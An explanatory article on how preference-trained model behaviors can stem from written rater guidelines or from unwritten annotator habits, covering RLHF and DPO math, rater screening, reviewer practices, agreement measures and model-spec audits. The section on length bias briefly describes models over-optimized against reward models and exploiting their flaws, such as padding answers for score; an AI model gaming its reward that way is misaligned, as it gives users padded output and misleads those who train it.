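# Tracing whether model behaviors come from written guidelines or from unwritten annotator conventions

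## How written rules and rater habits both reach a model

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which the developer shows raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) pairs of answers, records which answer in each pair they prefer, and adjusts the model to write more like the preferred ones. Raters who label a dataset for the same employer or project form a rater pool. They work from written guidelines, a document containing the developer's instructions, definitions and examples. They also judge by habits that the document neither states nor implies. An unwritten convention is a habit of this kind that many raters in a pool share.

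A model trained on raters' judgments can learn both the written rules and the raters' own habits. A chatbot may tell users to see a doctor because the guidelines required it or because raters liked answers that ended that way, and someone reading the answer cannot tell which. A developer who dislikes the behavior can rewrite the clause that caused it, but this won't help if the behavior came from the raters' habits. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training (everything that follows a model's first pass through a large body of text), Lambert calls the link from specification to data to behavior an "unaudited gap". Companies keep their preference training closed, so no outsider can check whether a model reflects the instructions its raters received.

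### From guideline to trained model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on sample answers so that it follows instructions. The best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from that fine-tuned model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several raters judged the same output. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the results to score any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its outputs score higher.

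Before labeling starts, the developer and the company that supplies the raters agree on instructions. Lambert describes these in *Preference Data* as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and people outside the lab normally don't see them. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, are a rare public example. In the version for the final evaluations, raters had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the examples of helpful behavior included "not giving overly long or rambling answers".

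In an example adapted from Lambert, a user asks for the capital of France, and the response generator (the model or models that write the answers for comparison) produces two answers. The short answer is "Paris." The long one is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." Both name the right city. A rule against rambling does not settle whether the nine extra words are help or padding, so the guidelines leave the rater free to choose either answer, which is called rater discretion. In Lambert's example, the rater picks the long one.

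The rater may also record how strong the preference was. Raters for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, used an eight-point scale, but developers reduced such grades to a win or loss before training the reward model, as Lambert notes. Each preference pair used in training contains the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It doesn't include the rater's reason or any guideline clause the rater had in mind.

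Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. If A, the long answer about Paris, has the same score as the other answer, it has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, presents the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

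To train the reward model, the developer minimizes the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the dataset. If the reward model at first scores the two Paris answers equally, its loss on this pair is 0.69. A 1-point lead for the long answer would lower the loss to 0.31, while a 1-point lead for the short answer would raise it to 1.31. Training on this label alone would increase the long answer's lead without limit, but labels from raters who choose the short answer in such comparisons keep the lead finite. If raters choose the long answer in 73 of every 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting lead is 1 point.

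Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model earns reward for high-scoring answers and pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the best solution to this trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β).

Suppose the starting model gives only these two answers, and gives the long one 20% of the time. With β at 0.5, a lead of 1 point multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 7.4, so it appears 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it appears more than 99.9% of the time, even though more than a quarter of the comparisons favored the short answer. Training can thus turn a leaning among raters into a nearly fixed habit of the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward longer answers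 in the preference data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above so that an answer's score becomes β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The developer can then train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls this objective the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under certain conditions, according to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), so the same labels can produce somewhat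 different models. A convention that shaped the labels can reach the model through either method.

### What a label leaves out

Four different things could lie behind the choice of the long Paris answer:

- A written guideline: some clause tells raters to prefer answers with useful context, and the rater applied it.
- An unwritten convention: no clause covers the case, but raters across the pool take a fuller answer as a sign of effort and regularly choose it.
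- An individual quirk: this rater likes historical dates and always rewards them, while colleagues do not.
- A random error: the rater misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, and on another day would have chosen differently.

Random errors, individual quirks and shared conventions affect a large set of labels differently. Random errors go in both directions, so they mostly weaken the preferences in the data. If a tenth of the labels were coin flips, the 73% for the long answer would fall to 71% and its lead from 1 point to about 0.89. One rater's quirk matters in proportion to the number of labels that rater supplied. Neither more data nor majority voting removes a convention, because additional raters from the same pool share the habit. If each rater independently picks the long answer 73% of the time, a majority of three picks it 82% of the time. Agreement among raters is a common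 check on label quality, but it doesn't help identify a convention, because a shared habit raises agreement just as a clear rule does.

The preference for longer answers is the best-known case, and it shows how hard it is to separate written rules from rater habits, even with plenty of data. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it described the model as often excessively verbose and gave two causes. Its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and the model was over-optimized, meaning it was trained so hard against a reward model that it exploited the reward model's flaws. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations included a clause against overly long answers. If ChatGPT's trainers had the same clause, their preference looks like a convention that conflicted with a written rule, but they may have read different instructions.

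Raters who reward longer answers may also be applying the word "helpful" as the developer meant it. People often favor detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and some users ask for detail outright, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that raters have a baseline preference for length even when quality hardly differs. The same difficulty arises on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, which collects votes from ordinary users. Some voters may go by length or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully, and *compar:IA* (2026) concedes that such effects are hard to separate from genuine preference. A convention found in a pool of raters may therefore be a habit they had before joining it.

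*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that, in the human preference data it examined, chosen responses were on average only slightly longer than rejected ones, and length alone could not separate the two groups.

The ambiguity carries over to the reward model. The long Paris answer has two more details and nine more words than the short one. A reward model that gives half a point per detail and nothing per word puts the long answer ahead by 1 point, and so does one that gives a ninth of a point per word and nothing per detail. Both predict the 73% exactly, so more labels on this pair could not distinguish them. Their scores differ when an answer is padded with nine empty words, which add a full point under the model that counts words and nothing under the one that counts details. A chatbot trained against the model that counts words would therefore learn to pad its answers.

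*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school math questions, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, gave verbose answers higher scores. Some state-of-the-art reward models penalized verbosity, which the paper treats as overcorrection. A chatbot may therefore be terse because its developer tried to fix an earlier length bias, regardless of what its raters preferred.

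### What it means for a behavior to come from a rule

A behavior comes from a guideline clause if changing the clause would change the behavior while the raters, prompts, response generator, starting model and training procedure stayed the same. Likewise, a behavior comes from the rater pool if using different raters, with the same guidelines and the same response pairs, would have led to a model that behaves differently.

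This works only if the behavior can be measured, for example as the average number of words in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Training involves chance, so a difference counts only if it exceeds the usual variation between repeated runs. Suppose a developer deletes the clause against rambling, has the same raters label the same pairs again, and retrains the model. If its answers grow longer, the clause had been keeping them shorter. If their length doesn't change, either the raters had ignored the clause or they would have marked down rambling without it. Raters' explanations don't settle whether the clause affected their choices, since a rater may cite a clause after choosing on other grounds.

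Guidelines and raters are two of four possible sources of a behavior. Any test that attributes a behavior to a rule or a convention has to exclude the other two.

The response generator can also shape what a model learns. Raters can choose only between the answers they are shown, and different models write in different ways. Suppose a generator's careful answers tend to be long and its careless ones short. Raters who care only about accuracy will then mostly choose long answers, and the reward model may learn to reward length even though no written rule or rater convention concerns length.

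What the model learned before preference training also affects its answers, because the formula for an answer's new probability includes the old probability as a factor. If the starting model had given the long Paris answer 1% of the time instead of 20%, the same labels with β at 0.5 would have raised it to 7% instead of 65%. When two answers score equally, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. Earlier training also affects the reward model, because developers usually build it by adding a scoring layer to an existing language model, as Lambert describes.

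This list counts individual quirks and random errors as part of the rater pool, so swapping one pool for another changes them as well as any shared conventions. Tracing a behavior to a convention therefore requires showing both that it comes from the pool and that many raters in the pool judged that way. Over-optimization can amplify a behavior from any of the four sources, which is one reason to hold the training procedure fixed.

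A behavior can have several sources at once, and they can interact. Imagine guidelines with a clause that rewards thoroughness, and a pool whose raters take length as a sign of thoroughness. The average length of the trained model's answers, in invented numbers, might look like this:

| | Pool without the habit | Pool with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines without the clause | 100 words | 110 words |
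| Guidelines with the clause | 105 words | 160 words |

Starting from 160 words, deleting the clause removes 50 words and replacing the pool removes 55. Doing both removes only 60, not 105, because most of the effect needs both the clause and the original pool. No single percentage of the length can therefore be attributed to the rule.

Backup causes are a different problem. If either the clause or the habit were enough on its own to produce 160 words, removing just one would change nothing, and a researcher who tested each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither had an effect. Only changing both at once would reveal their effect.

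### Raters and AI graders

Much of the comparing is now done by AI graders, which are AI systems that compare or grade outputs, usually by applying written rules. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert writes that AI feedback became the default after early debate about whether it worked. One obvious reason is cost. He estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though, and nobody outside them knows the exact mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models. Lambert also points to 2025 research in which the best mix sent hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. Where a company works that way, human habits probably have the most influence on cases that the written rules don't clearly settle.

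Anthropic's new constitution, published in January 2026, is an example of written rules. It is a long document on the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic said that Claude itself uses it to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. Other developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest artifacts for a museum exhibit. It has a hard rule that the answer must include exactly five artifacts and a softer principle that the answer's language should be engaging.

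A grader has no discretion in counting to five, but a good deal in judging whether an answer is "engaging." Coyne argues that when a language model decides whether a principle fits an answer, its understanding of the words comes from its pretraining data. AI graders therefore have unwritten habits too, though from a different source than human raters' habits, and the way to test for them is to replace the grader while keeping the rules. Lambert reports a rule of thumb in the field that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated data has little noise but more bias. If one AI grader labels a whole dataset, its quirks affect every pair, whereas a human rater's quirks affect only the labels that rater gave.

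## How raters come to share rules that nobody wrote

OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media. That many people can't settle every hard case by discussion, but they can still come to judge cases the same way. Some bring the same habits to the job, and others pick them up from reviewers and colleagues. Hiring and dismissal can also filter out people who judge differently.

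### Gaps in the instructions

A week earlier, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) had described a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Each contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. Under one of the project's instruction guides, an excellent answer is helpful, accurate, and "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style.

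Suppose a user whose dog has just died asks how to cancel the pet insurance. One answer opens with a sentence of sympathy, the other with a paragraph. Both are warm, and the guideline's wording doesn't settle how much warmth is appropriate. Other parts of the project's guides may, but at some point the written definitions no longer decide between answers and the rater has to choose.

Vague wording creates a convention only if something else leads raters to favor the same option. If half the raters favor the paragraph and half favor the sentence, the reward model learns no preference between them.

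When written guidelines leave a gap, raters often don't develop a shared rule to fill it. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labeling camera and sensor data for automated driving. One expert recalled guidelines that depended on which pedestrians were "relevant" but never strictly defined the word. Raters interpreted it differently, so they disagreed.

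Raters with a shared background can come to follow the same unwritten rule without any contact with each other. In its work on rule-based rewards, OpenAI reported that some raters judging answers about self-harm had favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Raters may also copy the same pattern from an example in the instructions.

Raters can lack a rule even when the developer wrote one. A perception expert at a data annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that raters should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines. Another interviewee described carmakers' requirements passing through suppliers and reaching raters incomplete or altered. Raters who have never seen a rule may improvise their own, and the developer, who has the full document, may assume that they followed the written one.

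### Hiring people who agree

A developer can also select for a shared habit without intending to. OpenAI's screening of contractors for InstructGPT is an early case, well documented in its 2022 paper on the model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers first labeled test material themselves. Candidates then flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by overall quality, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with the researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75%. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded on a seven-point scale with a soft cutoff of 6. Finally, candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech.

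Whether this is a good way to choose raters depends on their job. Coyne argues that a developer should pick people likely to reproduce its own judgments if it wants them to extend those judgments to cases it has no time to decide. If the raters are supposed to represent the public, the developer should choose them at random or assemble a representative group.

Researchers' rankings can reflect their tastes as well as their rules, which makes it harder to trace a behavior to its source. Suppose candidates must match the researchers' choices on at least 75% of 20 comparisons to be hired. The guidelines settle 14 of the comparisons, and every candidate gets those right. On the other six, the researchers happened to prefer the fuller answer. A candidate who likes brevity scores 70% and is rejected, while one who likes detail scores 100%. Even if the candidates were evenly divided between the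 two tastes, everyone hired would prefer fuller answers, though the guidelines don't mention length and the raters have never talked to each other.

Real candidates are less uniform, and OpenAI's figures show no sign that screening made its raters unusually alike. The screened raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. If the test had produced strong shared habits that other raters lacked, the screened raters should probably have agreed more often than the second group. The comparison is loose, because the groups may have judged different material and people from the same vendors may have had similar habits to begin with.

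Employers continue to select raters after hiring them. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) collects advice from a workshop of more than 30 annotation project managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. It suggests that managers first review the work of raters whose labels differ most from everyone else's. It also notes that employers often use quality statistics to set pay, award bonuses or impose penalties for crowd workers and some vendors. If the statistic measures agreement with other raters, a rater who departs from a convention is worse off even if the guidelines allow either answer.

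### Corrections and chat channels

Reviewers check raters' work and send back what they think is wrong. Each correction concerns one item, but a sensible rater will also apply it to similar items later. If the correction reflects the reviewer's personal taste, that taste can spread to everyone whose work the reviewer checks. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that raters had systematically mislabeled some subsets of data, such as red cars, and thought that supervisors might have interpreted the instructions differently.

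Tseng and colleagues recommend that reviewers put corrections in writing and refer to specific rules or examples. They say managers should consider changing the guidelines when a case calls for feedback the guidelines don't cover. They also want a written summary after any discussion by video or in person.

Another expert in the driving study said that teams labeling their own data may pass on details in meetings without documenting them, and that people then easily forget what was said. The labels stay in the dataset even after the reasons for them are forgotten. In a first-person account that Longreads carried, a contractor described waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk through a task with a reviewer. The contractor was hired and fired on seven projects between February and April 2026. Each time, the Slack channel and shared documents disappeared without explanation, so a dismissed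 rater could not have shown anyone what the reviewers had advised.

Chat channels can spread a ruling to many raters at once. OpenAI answered questions from InstructGPT's raters in a shared chat room. An answer there works like a rule for everyone who reads it, but it isn't in the guidelines unless somebody adds it. When raters answer each other, the advice may not come from the developer. Tseng and colleagues warn that raters of equal experience who consult one another instead of a manager may perpetuate a misunderstanding of the guidelines. They advise against any collaboration on subjective judgments because it introduces bias.

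The 404 Media reports describe written rules for OpenAI's contractors and advice the contractors give each other. The documents Cox obtained include instructions for reviewers, contractors whose work includes catching raters who use AI. Reviewers may not use AI detection tools, which the instructions call unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly and translation software. They must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They also may not tell raters why they suspect AI use, because raters who know the signs could hide it more easily.

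Most of what is known about how reviewers apply those instructions comes from individual contractors who spoke to Cox. One contractor said that people in the Slack channels often post an example with the question "Is this AI?" and that the answer is usually yes. Two of the three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is only an impression. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, confirmed that it immediately removes anyone it finds has used AI for a task, but gave no figures.

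These conditions could easily produce a convention. Reviewers have to judge by overall impression, without a detector, so they have good reason to consult each other, and verdicts in the channel can become the standard for later cases. Cox reports that reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work. Raters who don't receive that list can only guess at it from who gets dismissed. Honest raters might then avoid em dashes and work more slowly to avoid dismissal. Cox reports no evidence that they did, or that the verdicts changed which ChatGPT answers raters preferred.

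Such a rule would also be hard to classify because it is written down for reviewers but not for raters. A researcher who checked only the raters' guide would mistake it for a habit the raters had formed on their own.

Raters can converge by using the same AI. If a thousand of them paste their comparisons into one chatbot, its preferences will influence all their labels, and the result will look to the developer like a thousand people agreeing. Something similar can happen when software suggests labels in advance. An expert in the driving study described raters who trusted such suggestions too much and just approved them.

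A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they had either chosen answers at random or deliberately chosen the worst one. Either habit would be a convention only if many raters in the pool shared it.

### Shortcuts under time pressure

Checking two long answers for accuracy takes time, but a rater can see their length and formatting at a glance. Raters in a hurry might therefore all start judging answers by these features, even if they have never met.

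Many raters work in a hurry. In a Guardian investigation that Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a rater of Google's AI describes having ten minutes per task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the job's problems. Tseng and colleagues note that paying per item may also encourage speed.

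In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) measured shortcuts directly, though in a different task. They recruited 73 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. They instructed the workers to write challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone. They collected 1,225 questions and logged keystrokes and working time.

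They then computed six signs of low effort for each person, including spending little time, writing short questions, listing the correct answer first and copying wording from the passage. To check these signs, they gave participants puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Among the 49 who completed the puzzles, the signs correlated moderately with their puzzle scores.

Many of the questions did not follow the instructions. A model that was not given the passage got 42% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, and a model given only the passage's first and last sentences got 56%. Questions written by people who took more shortcuts were generally easier for such models.

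The shortcuts also affected models trained on the data. Malaviya and colleagues trained one model on questions from the third of participants with the highest combined shortcut score and tested it on everyone else's questions. Its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with an average of 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen participants. The gap was similar for participants who scored highest on copying alone, but there was none for those who kept reusing their own wording.

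Shortcuts were common but unevenly spread. About 14% of participants were in the top quarter on at least four of the six signs, compared with about 4% if the signs were unrelated. The study therefore partly measured a trait of particular people rather than a convention of the whole pool.

The study also gives little support to the idea that pressure causes shortcuts. People didn't take noticeably more shortcuts on longer passages or after writing more questions, and no average correlation with these factors exceeded 0.16. But the researchers didn't vary deadlines or pay, so a strict time limit could still matter. Raters who choose between two chatbot responses have fewer ways to cut corners than people who write questions, which might make them more likely to take the same shortcut.

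### Conventions that became written rules

Some projects turn their raters' habits into rules. Melamed (2018), in *Annotation Style Guide for the Blinker Project*, describes how one team did this while linking matching words in English and French Bible verses. The coordinator drafted general guidelines, and nine raters applied them to two sets of ten verse pairs. The coordinator sorted their differences into about 12 types. Four of the nine then met, briefly discussed each type and voted on how to handle it. Their votes became the detailed guidelines. When raters later reported new hard cases, the coordinator emailed the cases to everyone, collected votes and added the majority view to the next version.

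One of the detailed rules concerns French negation, which often takes two words where English has one, as in "ne ... pas" for "not". Raters must link both French words to the English one. They preferred to do this before the guide required it, but a researcher who compared the finished labels with the final guide would find that they match and might conclude that the guide had produced them. If the same people labeled the verses again without the rule, many might still link both words.

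In the Novelties project, raters' departures from the guidelines led to a new written rule. *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (Amalyy and Labatut, 2024) describes a collection of novels in which raters mark the names of characters, places, organizations and groups. An earlier version of the guidelines excluded the names of languages, but raters marked them anyway. Amalyy and Labatut think this happened because one word often names both a people and its language, as "French" does, and raters were already marking peoples as groups. A later version of the guidelines included languages under a category for miscellaneous names.

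Amalyy and Labatut don't specify whether the earlier version prohibited marking languages or just didn't mention them, so the raters' unwritten convention may have overridden a written rule or filled a gap. In both cases, people who read the same instructions made the same unrequested choice, which the wording of the guidelines alone would not have predicted.

When a project writes a convention down, it also has to decide what to do with older labels. Tseng and colleagues distinguish updates, which clarify the guidelines and leave earlier labels valid, from modifications, which change a rule and may require relabeling. The Novelties change looks like a modification, at least for texts whose raters had followed the old rule. If a project skips the relabeling, its dataset will mix labels made under both rules, while its guidelines will contain only the newer one.

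### Why agreement does not show that raters follow the guidelines

One common measure of agreement between raters, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. A shared habit can raise kappa just as much as a real standard can, whether that standard is the designers' own or some external fact. Coyne, however, writes that agreement suggests raters are converging on such a standard.

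Imagine guidelines that tell raters to choose the more accurate answer, and a dataset in which the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 85% of pairs. Raters in one pool apply the rule but each makes independent mistakes on 10% of pairs. Raters in the other pool ignore the rule and always choose the longer answer. If the longer answer appears first half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the results are:

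| | Pool that applies the rule | Pool that goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Choices that match the guidelines | 90% | 85% |
| Matches where the accurate answer is shorter | 90% | 0% |

Raters in the pool that ignores the guidelines agree on every item. Their choices also match the guidelines nearly as often as the other pool's, because longer answers are usually more accurate. The two pools clearly differ only on pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter. A manager who reviews only disagreements would never look at the work of the pool that ignores the guidelines, so Tseng and colleagues recommend also reviewing some of the items on which raters agree.

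They also recommend that at least 5% of raters' work consist of test items with answers prepared in advance. A random sample of pairs would not distinguish the second pool very clearly, because it would get about 15 out of 100 test items wrong, compared with 10 for the first pool. The test works much better if it includes many pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter.

If the developer's staff fill in the answer key to a rater test according to their own taste, a rater who shares that taste will pass without having read the guidelines. Matching the key is evidence of following the guidelines only where a written clause supports each answer. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT asked candidates to rank answers by overall quality, so a high score showed that a candidate agreed with the researchers' rankings, whether or not a written rule supported them.

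## How much the written rules leave for raters to decide

When no clause in the written guidelines applies to a case, or two clauses support opposite choices, something else determines the label. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, lists some candidates: extra instructions to raters, tie-breaking rules, the method for combining several raters' votes, and later stages of training.

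Tracing a behavior should therefore start with finding out which labels the guidelines could have produced. If a clause settles a comparison, an unwritten convention can change the label only by overriding that clause. Comparing the label with the guidelines won't help explain it if no clause settles the comparison.

### Measuring rater discretion

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, proposed a way to count the cases that a list of principles leaves open. For each preference pair, they ask which response better follows each principle, taken one at a time. The answer may also be "neither". Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

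- Consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favors each response.
- Indifference: no principle favors either response.

In one pair from the data, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response asks whether it would help to know how belief in God can be good for the friend, and it did better on balancing both sides and avoiding harm. The other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend, and it did better on helpfulness and obedience. The human rater chose the first response but could have used the list to justify either choice.

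Buyl and colleagues then define four measures of how a rater uses this freedom. Discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater disagrees with the consensus. Principle supremacy is the share of conflicts between two given principles in which the rater sides with the first. Principle priority uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these shares into one weight per principle. Discretion discrepancy measures how much two raters' rankings of the principles differ, from 0% if they are identical to 100% if one reverses the other.

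Supremacy is probably the most useful of these for finding conventions. If the guidelines don't rank honesty against kindness, but a pool of raters favors kindness in 90% of conflicts, that preference may well be an unwritten convention. A figure near 50% would suggest that raters differ or that the choice depends on the details.

The researchers applied the measures to two public datasets of human preferences, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 test pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422). Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on how a chatbot should behave. They had GPT-4o judge each pair under each principle.

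The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. The table gives results for human raters' general preferences, reward models the researchers trained on the labels, and several language models.

| | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy with human raters, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with human raters, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
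| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Trained reward models | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The human raters had never seen these 21 principles, so their 28.9% score does not measure how often they broke their own rules. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Some of the apparent arbitrariness may also come from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o scores below 1% because the test compares its choices with its own judgments. A single principle can count as a "consensus" if the other 20 favor neither response. A developer could get a more meaningful figure by using the clauses its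 raters received and having people check the AI grader's judgments.

When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, human raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, but no principle won every time. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

The reward models reproduced the raters' ranking fairly well, but the language models trained against them did not. A convention visible in the labels may therefore be weak or absent in the final model. But the researchers tested the language models by asking them which response was better, rather than by examining what they wrote. Llama-3 8B may have been a poor judge, since its scores were almost as bad before RLHF.

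### Looking for gaps in a published specification

Raters' guidelines are usually secret, but some companies publish a model specification describing how their models should behave. These documents often contain conflicts and gaps, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these conflicts and gaps by finding questions on which models disagree.

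The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, one of three AI models wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values. The researchers also generated versions in which the user already leaned toward one side. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers concentrated on a varied subset of about 300,000.

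Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 for strongly opposing it to 6 for strongly favoring it, and then the researchers had each response matched to the scale. Their measure of disagreement is

D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value's scores.

The researchers set the threshold for high disagreement on a value at a standard deviation of 1.5 across the models' scores, as when half the models score 3 and the other half score 6. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most models.

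To connect disagreement with the text, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three AI graders read the whole document and judged each answer. An answer failed if most of the graders called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers sampled 1,000 scenarios from each group:

| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
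|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

If five models take very different approaches to a scenario and the written rules are clear, at least one of them should probably comply. When all five fail, the rules may be at fault. The share of scenarios in which all five OpenAI models failed rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

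In such cases, the researchers found conflicting principles. Refusing a risky but possibly legitimate request violates the instruction to assume best intentions, while complying may violate a safety rule. They also found vague terms, such as an "objective point of view" on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. In another case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The graders passed every answer, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more useful ones, and a rater comparing two answers would have had to supply their own.

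Disagreement between models is more useful for finding weak spots in the written rules than for estimating how many there are. Even when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one answer passed in about 95% of scenarios. The graders also differed about what the text required, and their overall agreement was only 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. For example, one grader accepted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omissions made it inaccurate. In the range where the models disagreed most, all five answers failed in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one grader's objection was enough to fail an answer.

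Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, raise two further objections. Models may disagree because of their training rather than the text, and a defect that every model resolves the same way produces no disagreement. The second objection matters for tracing because raters who share a strong convention would also resolve a contradiction the same way every time.

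Xie and colleagues audited the Model Spec directly. Their system, VeriSpec, divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behavior. It then grouped related rules of equal authority and had a language model search for situations in which two rules apply but no response can satisfy both. It reported 13 candidate conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

In one of the five confirmed contradictions, a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in reply. One rule requires the model to add the comments without changing anything else, and another requires the code to run. Five cases among 405 rules suggest that outright contradictions are rare, although the search may have missed some. The search also wasn't designed to find vague wording or missing rules, which may leave raters much more to decide.

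### Recording the clause instead of the label

A specification audit finds gaps in the text, but not which clause a rater used. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose to record this during labeling. In the usual method, a rater reads an item and the guidelines and assigns a label. In guideline-centered annotation, the rater sees neither the possible labels nor how they relate to the clauses, and only records which clauses apply. A fixed table, which the researchers wrote in advance, then converts clauses into labels:

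item → clause (the rater's decision) → label (from the table).

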